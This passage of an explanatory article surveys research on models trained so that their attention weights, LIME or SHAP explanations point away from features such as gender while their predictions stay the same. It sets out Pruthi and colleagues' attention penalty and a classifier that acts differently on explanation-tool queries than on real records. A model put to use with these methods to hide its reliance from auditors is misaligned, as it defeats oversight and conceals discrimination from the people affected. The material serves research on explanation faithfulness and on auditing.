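# Models trained to produce misleading attention while keeping their predictions unchanged

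## Attention, LIME and SHAP as tools for checking what a model relies on

In machine learning, an explanation method gives each part of an input a number meant to reflect how much that part mattered to a model's prediction. Developers and auditors use such methods to look for discrimination that accuracy figures do not show. Since 2019, several groups of researchers have shown that a developer can train or build a model so that its explanations point to harmless features while its predictions stay the same or nearly the same. The methods involved are mainly attention weights, which come from inside a model, and LIME and SHAP, two tools that work from outside it.

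An auditor may want to know whether gender influences a model that reads a short biography and predicts whether the person is a surgeon or some other kind of physician. Gender is a protected attribute here, meaning a personal characteristic on which a decision should not rest. The model relies on it if changing or removing the gender words changes its predictions. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built this task in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, using web biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) had gathered for *Bias in Bios*. More than 80% of the surgeons in that collection are men. To make the model likely to rely on gender, Pruthi and colleagues kept only one in ten of the female surgeons and one in ten of the male physicians. One of their examples begins "Ms. X practices medicine in Memphis, TN", and the model predicts physician. The auditor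 needs to find out whether "Ms." contributed to that prediction.

### Attention weights

Many language models contain a step called attention. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced it so that a translation network would not have to squeeze a whole sentence into one vector of fixed length. The network turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector hᵢ, a list of numbers, and then takes a weighted average:

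c = Σ αᵢhᵢ

The number αᵢ is the attention weight of token i. A small trained part of the network gives each vector a score uᵢ, and the formula αᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ) turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. In a simple classifier, the final layer receives only c.

Suppose the input is "She practices medicine" and the scores are 1.79, 0 and 1.10. The exponentials are about 6, 1 and 3, so the weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. With the vectors (4, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 3), the average is

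c = 0.6·(4, 0) + 0.1·(0, 1) + 0.3·(1, 3) = (2.7, 1.0).

The final layer subtracts the first number from the second and answers "surgeon" if the result is above zero. The result is −1.7, so it answers "physician". An auditor who shades each word by its weight will see "She" stand out. In this toy case the shading is right, because "She" contributed 2.4 of the 2.7 that decided the answer.

In the toy case each vector belongs to a single word, but in most models hᵢ also contains information from the neighbouring words. The network of Bahdanau and colleagues reads the sentence once forwards and once backwards and joins the two results at every position, so each vector contains information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on nearby words. The vector at "practices" may therefore encode that the previous word was "She". An attention weight belongs to a position, and treating it as the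 weight of a word is an approximation. Pruthi and colleagues remark that practitioners often overlook this.

A gradient explanation takes the derivative of the predicted class's score with respect to each input value. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) did this for the pixels of an image. A large derivative means that a small change to that input value would change the score a lot.

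Gradients offer a rough check on attention, but how closely the two agree depends partly on whether the network mixes information from neighbouring words. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ranked the words of film reviews by attention and by gradient, then measured how well the rankings matched on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no correspondence. The average was 0.37 for a network that reads in both directions and about 0.65 for a simpler network in which each vector came from a single word. These results don't settle which ranking is wrong when they differ, because gradients are also an imperfect guide, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge.

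### LIME and SHAP

An auditor needs access to a model's internals to read its attention weights, but can use LIME and SHAP just by sending inputs and seeing the outputs, which requires the company to share much less.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by removing random words from a biography, and runs the classifier f on each copy. It then fits a linear model g to the outputs, choosing coefficients that minimize the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The features with large coefficients form the explanation, and LIME limits the number of features in g to keep the explanation short enough to read.

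A table with two columns can show how LIME works. Let gender be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and let the other column give operations per year in hundreds. Suppose the classifier's score for "surgeon" is 0.1 + 0.6 × gender + 0.1 × operations, but the auditor doesn't know this. A man with 200 operations scores 0.9. LIME varies his record and gets scores of 0.3 for a woman with 200 operations, 0.8 for a man with 100 and 0.2 for a woman with 100. The linear fit to these four scores has a coefficient of 0.6 on gender and 0.1 on operations, which shows the auditor the bias. In practice, the varied records can be less realistic than these. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) followed LIME's practice of adding random noise to each value in a table, which can produce a record with a gender of 0.4.

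This kind of check can be very useful when a model hasn't been trained to mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. But LIME put large coefficients on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this problem. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME also has its own weaknesses. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes several sources of uncertainty in its fits that can arise even when the developer is honest.

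SHAP instead explains how a prediction came to differ from the average prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the method on the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. SHAP treats the features as players and divides the difference from the average among them, so their contributions must add up exactly to that difference. It treats a feature as absent by replacing its value with background values, usually drawn from other records.

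For a linear classifier whose features are independent, a feature's SHAP contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. If half the background records are of men and the average is 100 operations a year, the same classifier's average prediction is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. For the man with 200 operations, gender contributes 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3 and operations contribute 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1. Adding these to the average prediction gives his score, 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. SHAP's figure for gender is half of LIME's, although the classifier is the same. SHAP's figures also depend heavily on the background records. If these were all of men, gender would contribute 0.6 × (1 − 1) = 0 to his score, even though the classifier would rely on gender as much as before.

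When features interact, the order in which SHAP restores them matters. For example, a classifier might output 1 for men who perform many operations and 0 for everyone else. If the background is a woman who performs few operations, restoring gender first adds nothing, and restoring operations then adds 1. In the reverse order, gender gets the credit instead. SHAP averages over all orders, so each feature gets one half. Because the number of orders grows rapidly with the number of features, Kernel SHAP estimates the contributions with a weighted linear fit much like LIME's, using weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from game theory. Both methods therefore rely on the classifier's outputs for artificial inputs.

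### Plausible explanations, faithful explanations and reliance

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it describes what actually drove the prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome.

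Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only how plausible it is. Nor does it help to ask whether explanations improve people's work. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, since the odd-looking highlights would warn them off the errors, and every explanation would still be false. They also refuse attention any special standing. That a model is interpretable by design is, in their view, a claim that somebody has to verify like any other. (They would rather grade faithfulness than treat it as all or nothing, because any explanation simpler than the model will go wrong somewhere.)

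Verifying it takes a measure of reliance that uses no explanation. One way is to delete the words in question or put neutral ones in their place, train the model again and compare the accuracies. Pruthi and colleagues did this for the surgeon task with three designs:

| Model | Accuracy with gender words | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Attention directly over single-word vectors | 96.3% | 93.8% |
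| Network that reads in both directions, with attention | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| BERT, a larger pretrained language model | 97.2% | 95.0% |

Removing the gender words, which make up only 6.5% of the text, lowers accuracy by two to three percentage points. Even a small gap is enough to show that a model uses these words, as long as the gap is real. If models of a given design cannot exceed about 93% accuracy without the gender words, then one that reaches 96% is using them, regardless of its attention weights.

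A model can rely on gender words even if retraining it without them doesn't increase its error, because other words may serve almost as well. To detect this reliance, an auditor has to keep the trained model fixed and change its input. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines a measure called model reliance. The auditor scrambles one variable across the records, so that it is no longer informative, and divides the model's loss (its average error) after the scrambling by its loss before. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that the loss doubled. In prose, no single column holds the gender, so exchanging "he" for "she" is a more natural test.

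### Attention as evidence of gender bias

*Bias in Bios* is a good example of how an audit might use attention, because De-Arteaga and colleagues used both sorts of evidence. They collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict the occupation. One was a bidirectional network with an attention layer, which they chose partly because it would be easy to interpret. They trained each classifier twice, once on the full text and once after deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs".

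Much of the evidence that the classifiers rely on gender does not depend on an explanation method. The simplest classifier, which records only which words occur, recognised 71% of the male surgeons as surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Removing first names and swapping the remaining gender words for their opposites changed 4.6% of the attention network's predictions, and 5.5% and 12.2% of the predictions of the two simpler classifiers. Deleting the gender words before training left overall accuracy roughly unchanged, so this reliance could not have been found by comparing accuracies alone.

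They used attention to examine what the classifiers relied on once the obvious gender words were removed. They first trained a separate network to predict gender from the cleaned biographies, and it was right 68.2% of the time on a sample where chance would give 50%. When they summed its attention weights for each word, "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently ranked highest across runs. For every occupation, the occupation network trained on cleaned text also gave "women" larger attention weights than the version trained on full text did, which they took as a sign that the word was acting as a proxy for gender. Their only justification for treating attention weights as evidence of what a network uses is one sentence, which states that the weights "indicate which tokens are most predictive".

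This seems a reasonable lead for further testing, but it is weaker evidence that the network relied on "women" than the pronoun swap, because nobody changed the word and checked the output. The paper's appendix reports that, when shown full biographies, the network trained without "she" gave the word much more attention than the network trained with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained word vectors, which let a network process an unseen word like related words from its training data. They may well be right, but the attention weight alone doesn't show whether "she" affected any prediction. They were also auditing their own networks, which they had trained only to classify occupations correctly, and they had no reason to make the attention look unbiased.

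### What someone can alter

Studies of misleading explanations alter the attention weights of a finished model, the trained model itself, or its behaviour on the queries an explanation tool sends. Results about one do not necessarily apply to the others.

Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights that trained models had computed with different ones, kept the rest of each model fixed, and checked whether the prediction changed. An auditor would never see these substitute weights, because the model does not produce them. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) similarly object that the method separates attention from the layers trained with it.

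Misleading attention is a more serious problem for an audit when it is trained into the model itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new models to imitate an ordinary model's predictions with different attention, and Pruthi and colleagues penalized attention to gender words during training. Such models compute misleading weights on every input without further intervention. An auditor who inspects the attention layer sees the weights the model actually computes, but those are the weights the developer wanted an auditor to see.

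A developer can fool LIME and SHAP without manipulating attention, because neither tool uses attention weights. Both rely on the classifier's answers to artificial inputs, so the developer can change only those answers and leave the biased decisions as they are. Slack and colleagues did this with a scaffolded classifier, which is biased on real records but harmless on the tools' queries.

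## Finding different attention weights that give the same predictions

An auditor who reads attention weights assumes that the model would have made a different prediction if its attention had been on other words. Jain and Wallace tested this by replacing the attention weights in trained models. Their results started a debate, which *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) later surveyed. Much of the debate is about whether weights that a researcher found by searching count as evidence against the weights that the model computed.

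### Searching one input at a time

Jain and Wallace tested a network on a negative film review containing the words "what a waste of time". The network put a large weight on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. They then moved the attention to different words, mainly "was", and the output was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

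They repeated the shuffling on all their datasets, which covered sentiment, news topics, medical diagnoses, question answering and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each input they kept the vectors hᵢ fixed, shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. This change was often small, even when one word had received most of the attention.

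A harder test is to look for weights that differ from the original ones as much as possible. This requires a measure of how far two predictions differ and another for two sets of weights. For predictions, Jain and Wallace used total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities:

TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σ |ŷ₁ − ŷ₂|

With two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) between two predictions is the absolute difference in the probability they give either class, so outputs of 0.90 and 0.88 have a TVD of 0.02.

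For attention weights they used Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), and compares each set of weights with m, the average of the two:

JSD(α, α̃) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(α̃ ‖ m)

The JSD is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and largest when no token has weight in both. In the second case, m is half of α wherever α has any weight, and likewise for α̃. Both KL terms then equal ln 2, so the maximum JSD is ln 2, or about 0.693.

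For an input x with original weights α, the search is for the weights α̃ that

maximize JSD(α̃, α) subject to TVD(ŷ(x, α̃), ŷ(x, α)) ≤ ε.

Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes add up across many possible answers. They searched for several alternatives to each α at once and added a term to reward differences among them. Instead of enforcing a strict limit during the search, they penalized candidates for exceeding ε. They improved the candidates step by step and kept the largest JSD among those that stayed within the limit.

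For many inputs, the search got close to the maximum difference of 0.693. A high weight on a single word did little to prevent this, and in every dataset some of these words could lose their weight without any real effect on the output. The clearest exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When the network had predicted that a patient was diabetic, different weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace think that a few words in these summaries are such reliable signs of diabetes that the prediction fails without attention to them.

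They concluded that nobody can say a model made a prediction because it attended to certain words, since it would have made the same prediction if it had attended to others. They admitted two weaknesses in this argument. The model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights, and a prediction can have more than one plausible explanation.

### Why such weights exist

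For a two-class classifier, other weights that give the same prediction almost certainly exist. The final layer turns the average vector c into one score, and if this layer is linear, the score is the weighted average of the scores that the individual vectors would get on their own. A film review in the IMDb dataset has 179 tokens on average. Its 179 weights must satisfy only two equations, one making them add up to 1 and the other keeping the score the same. This leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can move, though how far they can move depends on the vectors.

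In the earlier toy example, "She practices medicine", the three vectors on their own score −4, 1 and 2. The weights 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 give −1.7, which means "physician". Other weights also give −1.7, but "She" must keep a weight between about 0.54 and 0.62 because no other word counts towards "physician", so the JSD from the original weights can't exceed 0.17.

Suppose that the network reads the sentence in both directions, so that all three vectors contain information about "She", and their scores become −1.8, −1.7 and −1.5. The original weights still give −1.7, but so does a weight of 1 on "practices" and 0 on the other two, which has a JSD of 0.53 from the original weights. An auditor would see no attention on the pronoun, although the pronoun may have influenced every vector.

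Real networks seem to be closer to this second case. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, passed each vector separately through the final layer of a sentiment classifier. In their example, most of the vectors gave nearly the same probability as the complete prediction. They then trained networks with a penalty that kept each vector close to the vector of its own word, and measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. On IMDb the penalty lowered F1 only from 0.88 to 0.87. Shuffling the attention weights, however, now reduced it by 0.43, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary network. This is good evidence that weights are easy to swap when the encoder has already spread the relevant information over many positions. (The loss of 0.13 also shows that attention did some work in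 the ordinary network.)

Transformers, the kind of network behind BERT and current language models, have many attention components called heads. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors, one for each token in the input. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that different weights can produce exactly the same output when the input has more tokens than the rank of the matrix of vectors, which is the number of independent directions among them. For example, if a head's vectors have 64 entries, the weights on a 100-token input can change in many ways without changing the head's output.

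*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this analysis leaves out how the head computes its weights. The head uses other vectors, called keys, whose size also affects whether the weights are unique. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a way to convert the weights into a unique set that still adds up to 1. An earlier correction had removed the parts of the weights that do not affect the output, but the result was no longer a set of shares.

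### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter make a point similar to the one about keys. Their main objection to the 2019 experiments is that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the layers trained with them. Setting new weights by hand bypasses the attention layer, so it doesn't show that any trained network would put its attention on "was".

They also object that the search treated every input separately. It could change the attention weights in unrelated ways from one review to the next, whereas a real model must produce all its attention weights from a single set of parameters. This matters a lot for an audit, because a developer who wants to mislead an auditor has to hand over one model that works on inputs nobody has seen yet.

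Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining objection is that attention provides *an* explanation, and finding another one does not make it false. For example, if a review calls a film both "brilliant" and "moving", either word may be enough for a positive prediction, so a heatmap that highlights only "brilliant" could still be correct.

That seems right, but it is little help to an auditor who wants to rule something out. If a biography contains two sufficient reasons to predict "physician", and one is the pronoun, an explanation that mentions only the other reason does not show that the model ignored the pronoun. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly concede that, if an explanation has to be faithful, attention analysis does not help people understand a model that can produce many diverse sets of weights for the same prediction.

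### Models with uniform attention and models with different random seeds

Before looking for different weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all. They trained the same bidirectional network with all attention weights fixed and equal, so that it took a plain average of the vectors. On AG News, a dataset of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On posts about hockey and baseball, it fell from 0.942 to 0.934. They remarked that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both datasets from the rest of the study.

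The losses were larger for diabetes (0.775 to 0.706) and for telling chronic from acute anemia (0.938 to 0.899). The IMDb score fell from 0.902 to 0.879. SST, which contains single sentences from film reviews, was kept as a borderline case because its score fell by only 0.009.

These losses are smaller than they would be if the weights were replaced after training, because the other layers could adapt during training. Tutek and Šnajder put uniform weights into networks already trained with ordinary attention, and the score on IMDb fell by 0.10, about four times as much as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's retrained network. This supports the complaint about detached weights, although the two groups' networks were not identical.

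Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much attention varies when nobody tries to change it, by training eight networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters. On SST, the attention hardly changed between seeds. On diabetes, it already depended quite a lot on the seed for patients without the disease, so the large differences that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less impressive. An auditor also can't take unusual attention in such cases as a sign of tampering.

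### Training one model to have different attention

To meet their own objections, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete new network to give the same outputs with different attention. They call it an adversary. It is a manipulated model, and the ordinarily trained network that it imitates is the base model. For each input, training minimizes

loss = TVD(ŷ_new, ŷ_old) − λ · KL(α_new ‖ α_old).

The TVD term penalizes outputs that differ from the base model's. The KL term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the attention moves away from the base model's, and it falls most when the new network puts weight on tokens that had almost none in the base model. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. At λ = 0, the new network only learns to copy the base model's outputs.

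For each dataset they then reported the network with the highest F1 among those with an average JSD of at least 0.4 on the test set:

| Dataset | F1, base model | F1, manipulated model | TVD | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

A single network can have quite different attention from the base model across a whole test set and still predict as well. On IMDb, its probabilities differed from the base model's by only 0.014 on average. The small gains in F1 on IMDb and Anemia probably mean nothing, since the selection favoured high test-set scores.

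Wiegreffe and Pinter nevertheless stress that this was harder than the search on single inputs. Their example is a review praising "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The search could place all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained network gave each of several words an attention weight above 0.1.

The full results in their appendix are less favourable to attention than this example. With λ = 0.005, the IMDb network reached an average JSD of 0.691, almost the maximum, while its F1 was 0.888, only 0.014 below the base model and still better than uniform attention. On Diabetes, however, pushing the JSD to 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690, below the score with uniform attention. On SST, raising λ by 1% increased the JSD from 0.150 to 0.514, so the training result there appears to depend on very small changes in the settings.

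Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted TVD against JSD to see how quickly the predictions deteriorate as attention moves away from the original weights. A curve that stays low as JSD increases means that attention is easy to manipulate. Most of their curves had this shape. They accept this as support for Jain and Wallace, but say that searching on single inputs considerably exaggerates the effect.

Sarthak Jain and Sarah Wiegreffe, who were on opposite sides of the dispute in 2019, later gave a joint talk about it, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). They present two readings of a curve that rises quickly. The rise could mean that attention is hard to manipulate and therefore useful as an explanation. But the differences in prediction are small along the whole curve, and attention also varies a lot between random seeds, which would count against using it as an explanation.

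### Guiding a simpler model with the weights

If the manipulated weights explained the predictions as well as the original ones, they should be equally informative about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this with a simpler network that processes each word separately, without access to the neighbouring words. In both training and testing, they made this network average its word vectors using the attention weights that another model had computed for each text. A weight on "was" can help this network only if the word "was" is itself informative.

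They compared four sources of weights by the F1 that the simple network reached:

| Weights used by the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the base model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the manipulated model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

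On all four datasets, the base model's weights worked better than the ones the simple network learned on its own. The manipulated model's weights did much worse on three of the datasets, and on SST and IMDb they did worse than uniform weights.

On Anemia, the manipulated weights worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the dataset, where most examples are positive and a few words tend to indicate the answer. The manipulated attention also stayed closer to the base model's on Anemia, with a JSD of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets.

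This test used the manipulated networks with λ = 0.001, not the ones that Wiegreffe and Pinter selected for their F1. On IMDb, the manipulated network had a JSD of 0.615 and an F1 of 0.905, so it classified reviews as well as the base model did. Its attention weights produced an F1 of only 0.700 in the simple network. The likely reason for the difference is that the manipulated network's vectors contained information from other words, which the weights did not reveal.

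This is Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence that ordinary attention is not arbitrary. It shows that the base model's weights pick out words that are useful for the task, even to a different kind of network. It doesn't show that the base model relied on those words for a particular prediction, because a word can be a good predictor of the label in general without having affected the output an auditor is examining.

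Auditors might also use the test to catch some manipulated models, because weights that do worse than a plain average are suspicious. But the test would probably miss more careful manipulation. In the surgeon task, networks trained without gender words lost only two to three percentage points of accuracy. Attention that avoided those words but was otherwise sensible could therefore guide a simple network almost as well as unmanipulated attention.

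### Later criticism of the trained adversary

Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversarial training and decided they could not conclude much from it. The new network learns from the base model's outputs rather than the correct labels, so it must also reproduce the base model's mistakes. They argue that this pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and therefore towards similar attention. If so, different attention is easier to achieve than the experiment suggests.

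Some of Wiegreffe and Pinter's figures fit this suspicion. At λ = 0, where the loss had no attention term, the new networks' attention still ended up close to the base model's, with JSDs between 0.043 and 0.098. This could have other causes, such as similar starting parameters.

Tutek and Šnajder also point out that a high JSD does not show whether an explanation is misleading or a reasonable alternative. In the review of Peter Finch's film, if "moving" and "tom" start with equal weights, shifting a weight from "brilliant" to either word raises the JSD by the same amount, but only the shift to "tom" would mislead a reader. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs to know beforehand which words are relevant, and most of these datasets do not record that.

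Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, applied the same training to seven classification datasets. They reproduced the basic result, with JSDs between attention distributions from 0.194 to 0.664 and a TVD between predictions of at most 0.037. They report in one sentence, without figures, that the training failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference.

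Attention is plausibly harder to move in question answering, because the model often has to find one particular place in a text. Wiegreffe and Pinter had noticed that random shuffling disturbed answers to questions about CNN news articles more than outputs on the other tasks. In the question-answering examples that Jain and Wallace printed, the search had moved the attention to another occurrence of the correct word, which is hardly a different explanation. Still, one failed attempt with one training method is weak evidence that attention can't be moved in this task without changing the predictions.

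Wen and colleagues mainly studied whether the vectors that get the most attention also carry the most information about the output. They grouped the vectors by attention rank, putting the most attended vector from every text in one group, the second most attended in another, and so on. For each group they estimated the mutual information with the output, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the output. They then compared the groups' ranking by attention with their ranking by mutual information, on a scale where 1 means the same order. Bidirectional networks with Bahdanau attention averaged 0.92, and adversarial training lowered the figure by at most 0.09.

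Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that attention is robust to manipulation. But the result is about vectors, and the vector at "was" can be highly informative because it also contains information about the word "waste". They acknowledge that they have not connected the output to the words themselves.

### What each side can still claim

Jain and Wallace's most secure evidence comes from experiments that don't swap attention weights. They removed each word of a text in turn, ranked the words by how much the output changed, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. On IMDb the agreement was about 0.30, lower than the 0.37 between attention and gradients. They admit that the many unimportant words in a long review may lower this number. But the removal and gradient rankings agreed considerably better with each other, and noise from those words should have weakened that agreement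 too. Wiegreffe and Pinter called these experiments convincing.

Together with the swaps, this supports the strong claim that a heatmap of attention weights does not establish which words a prediction depended on. Jain and Wiegreffe record that Jain, replying to the objection that a prediction can have several valid causes, agreed but asked whether attention shows which of them the model used. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments don't answer that question, because none of them changed a word and checked whether the output changed as the weights would predict.

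Wiegreffe and Pinter's strongest claim is that ordinary training produces attention weights that contain real information about which words predict the label, and that an adversary usually destroys this information. Replacing the weights of a finished model does not refute this claim. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a short account for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) add that the usefulness of attention depends on the task and the dataset, and caution against any general verdict.

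By 2023 the two sides were close to agreement. Jain and Wiegreffe agree that attention in these older networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, but they think it is no longer very useful for explaining single predictions of large transformers. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters has 40 layers with 40 heads each, so an input of 100 tokens produces about 160,000 sets of attention weights. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and notes that the early studies mostly examined classifiers, not models that generate text.

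The 2019 experiments also don't cover everything an audit needs to, because they were designed to move attention as far as possible in any direction, and a developer with something to hide only needs to move it off a few words. If a pronoun has a weight of 0.1 and the developer spreads that weight over the other words in proportion to their existing weights, the JSD is only 0.036. This is less than the distance between the base models and the networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained only to copy the base models' outputs.

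## Training a model to give low attention to the words it uses

To hide a model's use of gender words, a developer has to make the model give those words little attention while still using them to predict. Pruthi and colleagues did this by adding one term to the training loss.

The developer first lists the words that attention should avoid, which Pruthi and colleagues call impermissible tokens. For the surgeon task, the replication code from the University of Amsterdam lists "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "himself", "herself", "hers", "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms". A developer who doesn't know in advance which words matter could list the few words that get the most attention in an ordinary model.

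### The penalty

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's parameters to reduce a loss L, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Pruthi and colleagues minimize L + R instead, where

R = −λ log(1 − αᵀm).

α is the list of attention weights for one text, and m is a list of the same length with a 1 for every impermissible token and a 0 for every other token. The product αᵀm is the total weight on the impermissible tokens. Pruthi and colleagues report its average over all texts, the attention mass. In the toy example "She practices medicine", with weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, m is (1, 0, 0), so αᵀm is 0.6 and R is 0.92λ.

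The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Pruthi and colleagues tried 0.1 and 1, and used 0 for the base model:

| Weight on impermissible tokens | R at λ = 0.1 | R at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.461 | 4.605 |
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.693 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

These values are on the same scale as L. At λ = 1, putting half the attention on gender words adds as much to the loss as giving the correct answer a probability of 0.5, no better than chance. At λ = 0.1, it adds as much as lowering that probability from 1 to 0.93. An attention weight of 0.01 on these words adds almost nothing to the loss at either value of λ.

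The logarithm also keeps the penalty effective when nearly all the attention is on impermissible tokens. The derivative of R with respect to the score uᵢ of an impermissible token is λαᵢ, so the penalty pushes the score down in proportion to the token's current weight. A simpler penalty of λαᵀm would have the derivative λαᵢ(1 − αᵀm). If the gender words had a total weight of 0.99, this derivative would be a hundred times smaller than λαᵢ, and the attention would hardly change.

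The penalty depends only on the attention weights, not on the vectors hᵢ or the prediction, so a model can reduce R without relying any less on the gender words. If those words help to predict the occupation, L still rewards using them.

R also doesn't specify which other words should get the attention, so L determines that too. In a biography, the weight can go to "medicine" or "surgery", which makes the result look sensible. Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss instead pushed the attention away from the base model's weights on all words, including useful and harmless ones.

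Similar training can make other explanation methods misleading. According to *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026), Heo and colleagues trained models in 2019 to give misleading results under Grad-CAM and LRP, two methods that highlight parts of an image. The 2026 paper presents a way to redirect the explanation maps of CLIP, a model that links images and text, without changing its predictions.

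### Models with many attention heads

BERT has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. It puts a special token at the start of every text and classifies the text from that token's final vector. Pruthi and colleagues penalized the attention from this token to the impermissible words, and they had two ways of combining the heads. One averages the penalty over the set of heads H:

R = −(λ/|H|) Σₕ log(1 − αₕᵀm).

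An auditor might look at the heads one by one, however, and find a single head that concentrates on gender words. The other version therefore penalizes only the worst head:

R = −λ · minₕ log(1 − αₕᵀm).

The formula takes a minimum because the logarithm is lowest for the head with the most weight on impermissible tokens. If one of twelve heads puts a weight of 0.9 on the gender words and the others put none, the average weight is only 0.075. The first penalty is then 0.19λ, while the second is 2.30λ.

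Real heads differed almost this much. In the unmanipulated BERT for the surgeon task, the attention mass averaged 13.9% over the heads but was 99.7% for the head with the most. An auditor who looked only at the average would have underestimated the attention to gender even though nobody had tried to hide it. Training with the second penalty at λ = 0.1 reduced the 99.7% to less than 0.001%, while accuracy fell from 97.2% to 97.1%. The first, simpler penalty reduced the average over the heads to 0.01%. With twelve heads, the highest head therefore had at most 0.12% on average, so a model trained with this penalty would also have passed a check of each head.

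Pruthi and colleagues modified BERT so that permissible and impermissible words could not exchange information with each other in any layer, and only the special token could attend to both. Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, learned from Pruthi and colleagues that the penalty applied only to the last layer, which contains 12 of the model's 144 heads. An auditor who checked the other eleven layers might have seen attention to the gender words.

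### The four classification tasks

To show that a model still relies on words it hardly attends to, an experimenter has to know that the model needs those words for high accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues chose or built four two-class tasks to meet this requirement.

The surgeon task needed the most adjustment. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) reports that a training set of the same kind of biographies had 7,521 male and 1,308 female surgeons, and 13,492 male and 13,156 female physicians. Physicians outnumber surgeons even among the men in this set, so someone who knew only a person's gender would do best to answer "physician" every time, and would be right 75% of the time.

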